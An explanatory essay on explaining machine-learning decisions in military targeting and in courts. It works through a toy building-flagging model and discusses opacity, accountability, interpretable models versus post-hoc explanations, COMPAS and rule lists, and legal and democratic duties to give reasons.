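# Explaining machine learning decisions in war and in court: what an explanation must deliver

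## Learned models and the question of who answers for them

Armed forces, courts and public bodies use learned models to help decide which buildings to strike, whom to detain and whose applications to refuse. A learned model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using a rule fitted to data rather than written by a programmer. People who act on the output may later have to answer for what they did to a superior officer, a judge or a parliament, even though they relied on a rule that they did not make and often cannot read.

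### From inputs to a flag

A very small model is enough to show the parts. Suppose an army wants to know which buildings in a city are in military use. Its developers collect past cases in which analysts established whether a building was in military use. For each building, they record whether a database listed it as military (input A) and whether anyone had recently seen military vehicles there (input B). With so few inputs, the developers can fit the model by counting. If 70 of every 100 buildings with A and without B turned out to be in military use, the fitted rule gives any new building of that kind a score of 0.7. Doing the same count for the other three combinations completes the model.

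| A: listed as military | B: vehicles seen recently | Score | Flag at 0.6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 | no |
| yes | no | 0.7 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.2 | no |
| yes | yes | 0.9 | yes |

To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, and this army flags buildings that score 0.6 or more. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to hit a home than to miss a headquarters, and counting past cases cannot settle that. At 0.6, buildings with a listing and no vehicles are flagged, and if new buildings resemble the old ones, three in ten of these are not in military use. A threshold of 0.8 would flag none of the buildings in this group.

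The model flags a building exactly when it has a listing. Input B, the vehicle sightings, changes the score but never the flag, so an officer who thinks the sightings caused a flag is mistaken about the model. The model also scores the database entry rather than the building itself, so if the soldiers moved out years ago and nobody corrected the listing, the score is still at least 0.7.

Models used in practice are much larger. Each additional yes/no input doubles the number of rows, so thirty inputs would need a table with more than a billion rows. Developers therefore fit a formula instead. A training procedure adjusts the formula's numerical weights little by little until the scores come close to the known answers. A neural network, the kind of formula behind most current AI, can have billions of weights, and its inputs may be pixels, phone records or words. Many of these systems still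 output a score, and somebody still picks the threshold.

### Why people cannot follow a model

A model is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), traced this opacity to three sources. The first is secrecy, when a company or state withholds the rule to protect a product or stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code. The third is complexity, which keeps even experts with full access from following the model. In Burrell's example of a spam filter, the developer can print the weight of every word, but the list is not the sort of reason a person would give for calling a message spam.

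The sources of opacity call for different remedies. The four-row table above is not complex, but if the army classifies it, the owner of a flagged building cannot learn that the listing was decisive. A court could remedy that by ordering disclosure, and could remedy a lack of expertise by appointing an expert. Neither step helps much with the complexity of a model with a billion weights. Opacity therefore depends partly on who is looking. The developer of a large network struggles only with its complexity, while a person it scored may also face secrecy and a lack of expertise.

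When writers on military AI call a system opaque, they often mean only that it is complex. The philosopher Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, uses the word this way, and distinguishes systems with too many interlocking functions for anyone to work through in practice from systems that nobody can understand at all because of how they learn. The difference matters little to a judge deciding a case. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, add the practical worry that there are too few methods for working out when a system will fail. This is a separate problem, because an army might know a model's error rate very well and have no idea how it reaches any one score. Making the computation readable is also different from explaining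 a single output.

### Software that advises and weapons that select

Decision-support systems inform or recommend a decision that a person formally takes. Blanchard and Bruun explain that in targeting, such software may filter and flag intelligence, forecast enemy movements or nominate targets. A program that gives a judge a risk score before a bail hearing is also a decision-support system.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human intervention. This wording is common, though there is no agreed international definition. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same words in its Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive's definitions depend mainly on the human operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A bill before the US Congress,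 the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, defines the term similarly.

The toy model could be part of a decision-support system, where its flag puts a building on a list that an analyst checks and an officer approves, or part of an autonomous weapon, where its flag releases a munition. The table of scores is identical in both. In the decision-support system, a false flag can lead to a civilian's death only if somebody believes it and acts on it, a step the autonomous weapon doesn't require.

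Even an autonomous weapon depends on human choices, though people make them earlier. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, gives the example of the Harpy, a munition that circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives on a match. People decided that active hostile radars were lawful targets, assembled the library and set how confident a match must be. The weapon selects which radar to hit. In the toy model, the corresponding human choices are the two inputs and the threshold of 0.6.

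Neither category requires a learned model. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts mines and close-in weapon systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, among existing autonomous weapons. Wood points out that many such weapons contain no AI, so they have no opaque model to explain. Decision-support software long ran on rules that experts wrote. The problem of explanation arises when either kind of system contains a learned model.

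The same machine can sometimes be a decision-support system in one use and an autonomous weapon in another. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it fires without waiting for the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that classification may have to depend on the particular use. They also show that decision-support systems are used at more stages of an operation. An autonomous weapon operates only during a mission, whereas decision-support software can help draw up the target list beforehand and assess the damage afterwards. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a person already chosen as a target arrives at a given place. A single strike may therefore depend on several outputs from different programs, and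 explaining one of them does not explain the others.

Diplomacy has concentrated on autonomous weapons, which states have discussed for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, their expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. That November, opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Explanation is already part of the debate. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and Sari reports that the draft of June 2026 would require a weapon's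 critical functions to be adequately traceable and explainable. A separate process for decision-support systems is still only one of the options that Blanchard and Bruun put to governments.

### Who must answer, and to whom

The states in the expert group provisionally agreed, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The ICRC takes the same view of decision-support tools in a submission to the UN, which places the duty to comply with the law on the humans who use a system and not on the system itself. Somebody must therefore answer for a decision made with a machine, but these positions leave open who must answer, to whom, and with what explanation.

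The word "accountability" is used loosely in politics. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, defines it narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify their conduct; the forum can ask questions and pass judgement; and the actor may face consequences. For example, an officer who approved a strike gives information and reasons to a board of inquiry. The board probes that account and then reaches a verdict, which may lead to anything from commendation to prosecution.

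This definition excludes several things that are often called accountability. If the army published its table of scores on a website, that would be transparency, which might help a forum but does not by itself make anyone answer questions. Telling the public in advance how a model works does not qualify either, because accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, though expecting questions can lead officials to change what they do beforehand. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. A model cannot be the actor because it has no obligations and no court can fine it.

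The forum must therefore find people, and there may be many. One clerk entered the building in the database and another failed to remove it; a developer fitted the scores; a committee settled on 0.6; an analyst passed the flag along and an officer approved the strike. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways a forum can deal with it. It can hold the organisation liable as a whole, make the person at the top answer for everyone, hold any member responsible for everything, or judge each person on their own contribution. Bovens finds the individual approach the most morally defensible when punishment is at stake. It also requires the most evidence, because the forum has to establish what each person did and, for most kinds of fault, what they knew. Holding the organisation liable requires much less evidence, but Bovens noted that most European countries gave public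 bodies immunity from criminal prosecution.

Explanations take time that people could spend on something else, so nobody demands one for every decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) identifies three conditions under which society usually expects an explanation: the decision affected somebody other than the person who made it; knowing whether it was wrong would be useful, for instance in awarding compensation; and there is some reason to suspect an error. The last condition is hard to meet for a person affected by a secret model, who may not know that a model played any part.

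According to the same account, people then usually want to know one of three things: which factors mattered most, whether changing a given factor would have changed the result, or why two similar cases came out differently. All three questions have answers in the toy model. Suppose a building with both a listing and vehicle sightings scored 0.9 and was flagged. The listing mattered most, because without it the building would have scored 0.2 and not been flagged, while without the vehicles it would have scored 0.7 and still been flagged. A neighbouring building with the same vehicles outside was not flagged because it was not in the database.

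Whether such answers are enough depends on who is asking, and at least seven kinds of people may ask.

| Who asks | When | What the answer is for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | before acting on an output | deciding whether to rely on it in this case |
| Commander | before approving the use of a system, and after an incident | setting limits on its use; answering for subordinates |
| Developer | in testing, and after a failure | finding and repairing the fault |
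| Investigator | after harm or a complaint | establishing what happened and who contributed |
| Court | after a charge, claim or appeal | judging whether conduct or a decision was lawful |
| Affected person | after a loss, a detention or a refusal | deciding whether to contest it, and on what ground |
| Legislature | in routine oversight, or after a scandal | changing the law, the budget or the minister |

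The operator and the developer are not forums, because they want to use or repair the system, not to judge anyone. Wood argues that explanations of how a model works help developers and troubleshooters far more than the soldiers who deploy it, for whom it matters more to be able to predict its behaviour. A commander judges subordinates and answers to superiors, and so is both a forum and an actor. Investigators may have no power to punish, but they can still hold someone to account if a parliament or a prosecutor acts on their findings. The affected person has the most obvious interest in an answer but often the least power to get one, and so usually needs a court or an ombudsman to ask for it.

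What does each of these people need, and can an explanation produced after the fact supply it? In the toy building example, an investigator with the same version of the model and the same database entries can rerun the model, get 0.9, and confirm that the listing produced the flag. A developer might need nothing more. A court trying the officer would also want to know how old the listing was, whether the officer knew, and what else there was time to check, and rerunning the model can't establish any of these.

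## Interpreting a model and explaining its output

The four-row table in the toy example lets an officer read the army's whole rule for flagging buildings and give the reason for any one flag ("this building is in the database"). Suppose the army replaces the table with a neural network that takes in satellite images. Nobody can read the rule any more, but people still want reasons, so the developers write a second program that supplies them. The table is an interpretable model, meaning a trained person can read and follow its computation. The second program produces post-hoc explanations, which are separate accounts, made after training, that are meant to make a model's output understandable. An explanation is faithful if it states what determined the output. The officer's reasons are faithful because the officer reads them off the rule, but the second program's reasons might not be.

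### One word with several meanings

Other writers define these terms differently. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms for the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. According to *NEWRON* (2021), Arrieta and colleagues distinguish interpretability, a passive property of the model, from explainability, which covers any action taken to make the model's workings clear. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, describe four kinds of system. An opaque system gives no insight into its mechanism. An interpretable system has mathematics that a user can study. A comprehensible system produces words or pictures from which the user can work out a reason. A truly explainable system would also construct the line of reasoning.

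The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the sharpest distinction between interpretable models and explanations of opaque ones. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its developers have restricted its form, for instance by allowing only a few inputs, so that it is useful to someone or respects what is known about the domain. Rudin thinks there can be no all-purpose definition because what counts as interpretable differs from field to field. But a second model that imitates an opaque one never makes the opaque one interpretable, and Rudin would rather call its products "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

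These differences matter when a contract or statute uses the word "interpretable". A neural network might come with heatmaps, which mark the pixels that most affected its output. Doran and colleagues would call it comprehensible but not interpretable, and Rudin would call it a black box with an explanation attached. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) counts heatmaps as one kind of interpretability. A supplier could therefore promise an "interpretable" system in Lipton's sense to a buyer who understood the word in Rudin's.

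### Lipton's division

Lipton wrote because papers kept claiming interpretability without saying what it was. His division has two main branches. Transparency concerns how the model works, and it comes at three levels:

- A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and step through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has a meaning that somebody can put into words.
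- It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for example that it will settle on a single solution.

The toy table passes at all three levels. Anyone can look up a row in seconds, both inputs have plain meanings, and the developers fitted it by counting. A deep neural network fails at the first level and also at the third, where people know that its training procedure works but cannot guarantee beforehand that it will work on a new problem. Investigators of a past decision will usually care least about the third level, because the model has already finished training.

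The other branch is post-hoc interpretability, which covers verbal explanations, pictures, similar past cases and simple approximations of the model around one case. These can tell a person something useful without showing how the model works. Lipton observes that people offer only this kind of explanation. Nobody can step through the calculations in an officer's brain, and people may decide by one process and explain by a quite separate one. A plausible explanation given afterwards can mislead, whether a person or a program produces it. Lipton's example is admissions officers who credited applicants with "leadership" or "originality" in decisions that disguised racial or gender discrimination.

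### What people want to know when they ask why

Transparency in Lipton's sense gives a person the whole computation, but people seldom ask for that much. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Miller calls what happened the "fact" and what the questioner expected instead the "foil".

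His example is a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If a user asks why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. A complete explanation of "beetle" would also have to mention the wings, eyes and missing stinger, because bees and flies have six legs too. The foil is often unspoken, and the right answer depends on it. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning.

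In the toy model, the question "why did the army flag this building?" has at least two good answers. If the foil is the unflagged building next door, the answer is that this building is listed. If the foil is the same building last month, when it had no flag, the answer is that a clerk added the entry last week, a fact about the database that does not appear in the table of scores.

Miller also found that explanations are selective, since people pick one or two causes out of very many, and social, since people tailor them to what the listener already believes. These findings describe which explanations satisfy people, not which are true. Miller notes that a designer who wants users to trust a system might do better with a less likely explanation that convinces them. In court or before a board of inquiry, choosing an explanation on that basis would be a reason to distrust it.

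Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, used Miller's findings to criticise their own field. They argue that most research on explainable AI builds simple models that approximate complicated ones, and that these resemble scientific models more than everyday explanations. They compare them to Newtonian physics, which engineers use safely every day because they know it fails at very large and very small scales. A person who receives a simplified model of a credit score or a threat score usually doesn't know where it fails, so the model can mislead them. An expert who does know can use it as a do-it-yourself kit for working out answers to many "what if" questions.

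### Rudin's argument, step by step

Rudin goes further and wants people to stop relying on such approximations where the stakes are high. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation that agreed with the model everywhere would be the model.
2. Any simpler explanation is therefore sometimes wrong about the model.
3. People who cannot tell when an explanation is wrong cannot trust it, or the model behind it.
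4. For most high-stakes decisions, developers can find an interpretable model that is about as accurate.
5. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

The first step is false if read strictly, because the rule "flag every listed building" agrees with the four-row table on every flag but is simpler. Rudin's answer, that the army should then replace the table with the one-line rule, is sound advice for an army choosing a model. But it doesn't help a board of inquiry investigating last year's strike, because the officer acted on the old model and the board has to examine that one.

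Rudin points out a worse difficulty, which is that an explanation can agree with a model's outputs and still be unfaithful to the model. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. If so, the explanation "predicted to be arrested because he is black" might match the predictions well but name the wrong cause.

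The second step, that simpler explanations are sometimes wrong, holds for an explanation that tries to imitate the whole model, but it fails for many statements about a single case. "Without the listing, this building would have scored 0.2" is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the output. It is incomplete, because it covers only two rows of the table, but it is exactly true. Mittelstadt and colleagues stress that a program can compute such statements exactly, even for an opaque model.

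Rudin objects that counterfactual explanations may not be useful even when they are true. A bank might truthfully tell a refused applicant that she could get a loan either by cutting her debt by $5,000 and increasing her savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week, but it can't know which would be easier for her. Rudin also accepts that a short reason can be true of a large model. If a bank refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred written conditions, it need only show an applicant the one she met.

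To support the third step, Rudin imagines an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time, which means it is wrong 10% of the time and the user doesn't know when. The claim that the user doesn't know when is a little too strong, since anyone who can run both the explanation and the model can check whether their outputs agree in a given case. But this check can't show whether the same inputs were responsible for both outputs, as the COMPAS dispute showed.

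Whether a partly wrong explanation is good enough depends on what it is used for. A developer looking for faults can use it for hints and test each one. Doran and colleagues point out that doctors give patients a simplified account of a diagnosis and other doctors a technical one, and they think the simplification may be desirable. But a defendant deciding whether to challenge a score needs the explanation of that score to be right, and an average agreement of 90% does not ensure that it is.

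So the argument holds in a narrower form. It is strongest against programs that imitate an opaque model and present the imitation's reasons as the model's own. Its conclusion also depends on the fourth step, the factual claim that an interpretable model of similar accuracy is available.

### The rule list and COMPAS

Rudin's best-known evidence comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper of which Rudin is a co-author. They wrote an algorithm called CORELS that searches for the best short list of if-then rules and proves that no other list of the same kind does better on the training data, counting both errors and length. They ran it on 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score in 2013 or 2014, to predict who would face a new charge within two years. One of the resulting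 models is short enough to give in full. It predicts a new charge for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences,

and no new charge for everybody else.

Angelino and colleagues split the records into ten parts and tested rules on each part after fitting them to the other nine. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across the ten tests. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.9, when a medium or high score was counted as a prediction of a new charge. The half-point difference is small compared with the variation between tests, so it is not evidence that either method is more accurate. Both methods wrongly predicted a new charge more often for black people than for white people, although the rules do not include race.

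Rudin criticizes COMPAS for using more than 130 pieces of information. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms for a rule that needs only age, sex and prior offences.

The result is weaker evidence against complex models than it appears. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so it isn't a learned model, and Rudin says its documentation suggests people could follow COMPAS if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts gained no accuracy by accepting a secret and much longer questionnaire. Angelino and colleagues also report that their rules match random forests, which are learned models made of many decision trees and hard to read. But a program that predicted no new charge for everyone would have been right for 54% of the people in the data, and no method was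 right much more than two-thirds of the time. When records hold so little information, a complex model has little room to improve on a simple one.

Rudin also cites a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well, and one won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, while interpreting the models and then correcting the data brought much larger gains. Rudin hypothesises that a limited dataset usually permits many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that with so many, at least one is probably simple.

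### Where the accuracy gap stands

Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. The statistician David Hand had already found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, a result cited in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020). But opaque models have improved since then, including on tabular data, where Rudin's case was strongest.

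The most recent figures come from *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* by Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), who tested many methods on 386 classification problems from four collections. The opaque model in the comparison, TabICLv2, is a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from any table of examples. Logistic regression gives each input one fixed weight. An additive model is more flexible because it gives each input its own curve and bases the prediction on the sum of the values read off the curves (*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, 2025). A person can inspect the curves one at a time.

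| Collection | Logistic regression | Additive model | Hybrid (TICL³) | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 76.4% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite | 80.6% | 86.5% | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| TALENT | 73.8% | 77.9% | 81.7% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena | 78.0% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 83.9% |

The additive model is 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points less accurate than the opaque one, and logistic regression is 5.9 to 10.8 points less accurate. At the largest gap, the additive model makes about 51 more mistakes per thousand decisions than the opaque one. These figures are averages, and Eisenberg and colleagues gave every method at most 1,600 training examples, so the results are weak evidence about very large datasets.

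Eisenberg and colleagues developed the hybrid themselves, and it comes within 1.6 points of the opaque model everywhere. For each new case, the opaque model selects similar past cases, and the program fits a simple weighted sum to the opaque model's predictions for them. That sum makes the final prediction, so a reader can see what each input added to the score. Eisenberg and colleagues class the method as interpretable by design, but they acknowledge that a reader cannot tell from the weights why the opaque model selected those past cases. An input with a weight of zero may still have influenced the selection. By the definition given at the start, only the last step of this method is interpretable.

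Averages also hide large differences between problems. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and the best opaque model scored 0.716. On another, the better of two conventional readable models scored 0.448, the best opaque model scored 0.638, and the paper's own neural network, which it classes as fully interpretable, scored 0.634.

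Developers also cannot easily tell in advance which readable model to choose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. An additive model tended to perform best on classification problems, but the other methods had no consistent ranking, and the measurable features of a dataset did not predict which method would perform best. Developers therefore have to try several, and some are slow to train. An algorithm that searches for the smallest good decision tree took about a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary decision tree algorithm, and produced a much smaller but slightly less accurate tree.

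For tabular data, then, interpretable models are less accurate on average, though the gap is usually small and occasionally large. Rudin made two proposals that fit this evidence better than a general rule for or against opaque models. One would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable one exists. The other, which is weaker, would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A court or ministry could then see how much accuracy, if any, it would gain by giving up readability.

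The case for simple models is weaker for images, sound and free text. Rudin concedes that the choice of algorithm makes a real difference when the inputs are pixels or sound files, and the hypothesis about many equally good models is less reassuring there, because few kinds of model do well. Lipton describes medical monitoring data on which simple linear models could approach a neural network's performance only after experts had reworked the inputs so heavily that they were no longer easy to understand. This limits how far the evidence from Broward County applies to war, because a bail score uses age and prior offences, while much military intelligence consists of drone footage, radar signals and intercepted speech.

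For images, Rudin proposes a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures. It labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows, and the label actually depends on those resemblances. Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the opaque networks the developers built it from. But the network also learns what counts as a resemblance, and a person looking at two matched heads can't see why the network treats them as similar.

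### Large trees, nameless inputs and wrong records

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes/no questions, and people often give it as the standard example of an interpretable model. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that nobody can work through a very large number of simple rules in their head, and Lipton concludes that a deep tree may be less transparent than a small neural network. Yet in a balanced tree with ten thousand nodes (each a question or a result), any single case passes through only about thirteen questions, which a clerk could check in a few minutes. A detainee can therefore get a complete and faithful account of what determined her own result. But an inspector who wants to know whether the tree ever treats two similar people differently would need a computer to search all ten thousand nodes.

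A linear model with meaningless inputs has the opposite defect. Suppose the score is 0.4 times input 17 plus 0.6 times input 52, where both inputs are numbers that an earlier program derived from phone records. The score is easy to calculate, but nobody can say what it measures. In Lipton's terms, the model is simulatable but not decomposable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), the survey by Arrieta and colleagues, holds that every simulatable model is also decomposable, so its definition of simulatability must require more than being able to do the arithmetic. Even when inputs have names, their weights can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

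In the last case, the rule is readable and its inputs are plain, but the records behind it are misleading. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The records were accurate, but asthmatic patients had survived more often because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients alive. An interpretable model helps here because a doctor who reads "asthma lowers the risk" will suspect a mistake, based on medical knowledge that is not in the model.

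Sometimes the reader lacks that knowledge. An officer can immediately understand the rule "flag every listed building" but can't tell from it that a listing is out of date.

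## Causes, reasons and justifications as answers to "why?"

Suppose the listing in the toy example is out of date. The soldiers left two years ago, families moved in, and nobody corrected the database. The building has a listing and no recent vehicles, so the model gives it 0.7 and flags it. An officer approves a strike, which kills several residents. If a board of inquiry then asks why the army struck the building, it could want a cause, a reason or a justification.

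The board may want the cause of the model's output. "The building was listed" is a true answer, because without the listing the score would have been 0.1 and there would have been no flag. The board may instead want the officer's reason, the consideration on which the officer acted. The same answer is true if the officer saw the listing and relied on it. Or the board may want a justification, an argument that the rules permitted the strike given what the officer knew or should have known. The listing alone is not enough for that. If the officer could see the date of the entry and ignored it, the stale listing does not justify the strike. If nobody could have discovered the mistake in time, the officer may have a defence, because the law of armed conflict compares a commander with a reasonable one who had the same information.

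The cause, the reason and the justification can also be different facts. If the officer ignored the listing and acted on an informant's tip, the listing caused the flag, but the tip was the officer's reason. If investigators later find a command post in the cellar that nobody had known about, the command post counts in favour of the strike, but it was nobody's reason, and an officer who didn't know about it cannot use it as a justification.

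In philosophy, a motivating reason is the consideration that moved a person to act, and a normative reason is a consideration that really favours the act. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use this distinction to argue that people should stop asking for explanations of opaque models. They argue that a good explanation requires motivating reasons, which post-hoc methods cannot supply, while a justification requires only normative ones. They conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, add that fairness and the ability to contest decisions depend more on understanding why a decision is correct than on seeing inside the algorithm.

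This is persuasive where someone can show that a decision was correct without knowing how it was made, but less so where the rule concerns the decision-maker's motives. A landlord who turns away a black applicant because of race has discriminated, even if the applicant's credit record would have been a good reason to refuse.

### When the law requires reasons, and what they are for

Doshi-Velez and colleagues found no single rule in United States law about who must explain a decision. Because liability is strict, a person hurt by a badly designed product can recover damages without any inquiry into how the manufacturer chose the design. A judge must give reasons for a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error, but nobody can make jurors explain why they believed a witness. One defence of exempting jurors is that if they had to explain their verdicts publicly,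 they might choose popular verdicts over legally correct ones.

Government agencies must publicly explain a new policy. Courts then usually presume that individual decisions under it are correct, and an agency need only show that a decision was not arbitrary. Some national security decisions may need no explanation at all. In most discrimination cases, the complainant must first produce some evidence of intentional bias. In jury selection, employment and housing, however, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or sex can be enough to make the decision-maker explain. This exception helps complainants challenge an opaque model, because they can collect its outputs without seeing inside it.

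Why do legal systems require reasons at all? Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four functions:

1. Reasons improve the decision. A person who expects to have to defend a decision takes more time and care over it.
2. Reasons support due process. The person affected can judge whether an appeal is worthwhile and prepare one, and a reviewing court has a record to work from.
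3. Reasons respect human agency. They treat the person affected as someone who deserves an argument, and they let the decider act as a rational agent.
4. Reasons strengthen the decider's authority. People accept a decision more readily when they know the grounds for it, and those grounds guide later cases.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues then argue that when a machine replaces the human decider, the explanations it offers to the people affected serve only the fourth function. They do not serve the first, because having to explain itself does not make a program more careful. The second fails in practice, because post-hoc methods produce clues that an expert has to interpret, and most people cannot read a chart of feature importance. The third is doubtful because no human decider is left to show respect. The fourth worries them because machine explanations serve it too well. They cite research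 in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification.

The argument is weaker for decision-support systems, where a person still decides. An officer who has to write down why they accepted a flag may well slow down and check the date of the listing. Having to give a reason is mainly what prompts the check, but an explanation of the flag helps the officer see what to check. The objection about due process is also too sweeping. If the owner of the building learns that a database entry triggered the flag, they can reply without an expert's help that the soldiers left two years ago.

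### Explaining power to the public

An explanation can also matter to people whom the decision did not touch. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern with computational systems owe explanations mainly to the political community. The argument has four steps:

1. Governing gives some people power over others, which is in tension with individual liberty, equality between citizens and collective self-government.
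2. Good results alone do not remove this tension. The right people must hold the power, and they must follow proper procedures.
3. Neither condition can be met in secret, because citizens who cannot tell who decided, or how, cannot enforce the limits they set or withdraw their permission.
4. Officials must therefore be able to explain their decision systems to any reasonably competent citizen.

Lazar illustrates the third step with a town that lets a computer pick a hundred litter constables at random. The computer notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day none of them can prove they are constables, and Lazar doubts their orders give anyone a reason to obey.

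The duty is to be able to explain decisions when citizens ask, but this doesn't require explaining every weight in a neural network. Citizens need to know which rules officials applied, what data they used, whether a small change in the input would have reversed the result, and what each person contributed. Lazar's example is Robodebt, an automated Australian system that sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits. The system estimated their incomes by averaging, a rule the government had no right to apply, and people could discover this without any theory of machine learning.

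Secrecy is a difficulty for this view, and Lazar answers it with a military example. Armed forces need not explain AI-assisted decisions to the adversaries they harm, because doing so would undermine their strategy. They should still explain them, in a secure setting, to the elected representatives of the civilians they protect, because they act in those civilians' name and with their resources. A decision can therefore be secret from the enemy and still open to scrutiny. But a strike can also harm people who are not adversaries, such as the families in the wrongly listed building. Those families do not vote for the parliament that hears the explanation, so any claim they have to an explanation needs another basis, such as the law of armed conflict.

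Lazar also argues that officials need to do more than show that their decisions were right, because that leaves open how they decided and whether they had the authority, and even a dictator can be wise and kind. He adds that the public may need an explanation most when a decision was unjustified, which is a good answer to Babic and colleagues. If the officer ignored the date on a stale listing, there is no justification to give, but the board still has to find out what went wrong.

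In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk agrees that the public needs to scrutinise these systems but thinks advocates of explanation have neglected what a good explanation would contain. Officials might have to defend five things: the result in one case, the decision rule, the choice of what the system optimises, how well its developers trained it, and its effects on society. Counterfactual explanations and disclosure of the model mainly address the first two. Pamuk wants officials to defend the other three by standards that citizens can argue about politically. In the toy example, officials would have to defend setting the threshold at 0.6, a choice that an explanation of one flag would not mention.

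### Layers for different recipients

A military system has to satisfy several audiences at once. Preece and Cerutti (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, work sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, distinguish six: the system's creators, its operators, the executors who decide on the basis of its outputs, the subjects of those decisions, the people whose data trained it, and examiners such as auditors. The proposal, which first appeared in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), is to pack one "explanation object" with enough information for all of them and let each recipient take out what they need. It has three layers:

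- Traceability links the explanation to the model's internal states, so that it is not entirely a story made up afterwards.
- Justification connects features of the input to the output in terms that mean something to a person.
- Assurance refers to policy, to give recipients confidence that the system does the right thing.

The 2018 paper gives the example of a wildlife monitor that labels an image "gorilla". The first layer of explanation maps the pixels that mattered, the second names the gorilla features in those pixels, and the third uses test cases to show that the system does not label humans as gorillas.

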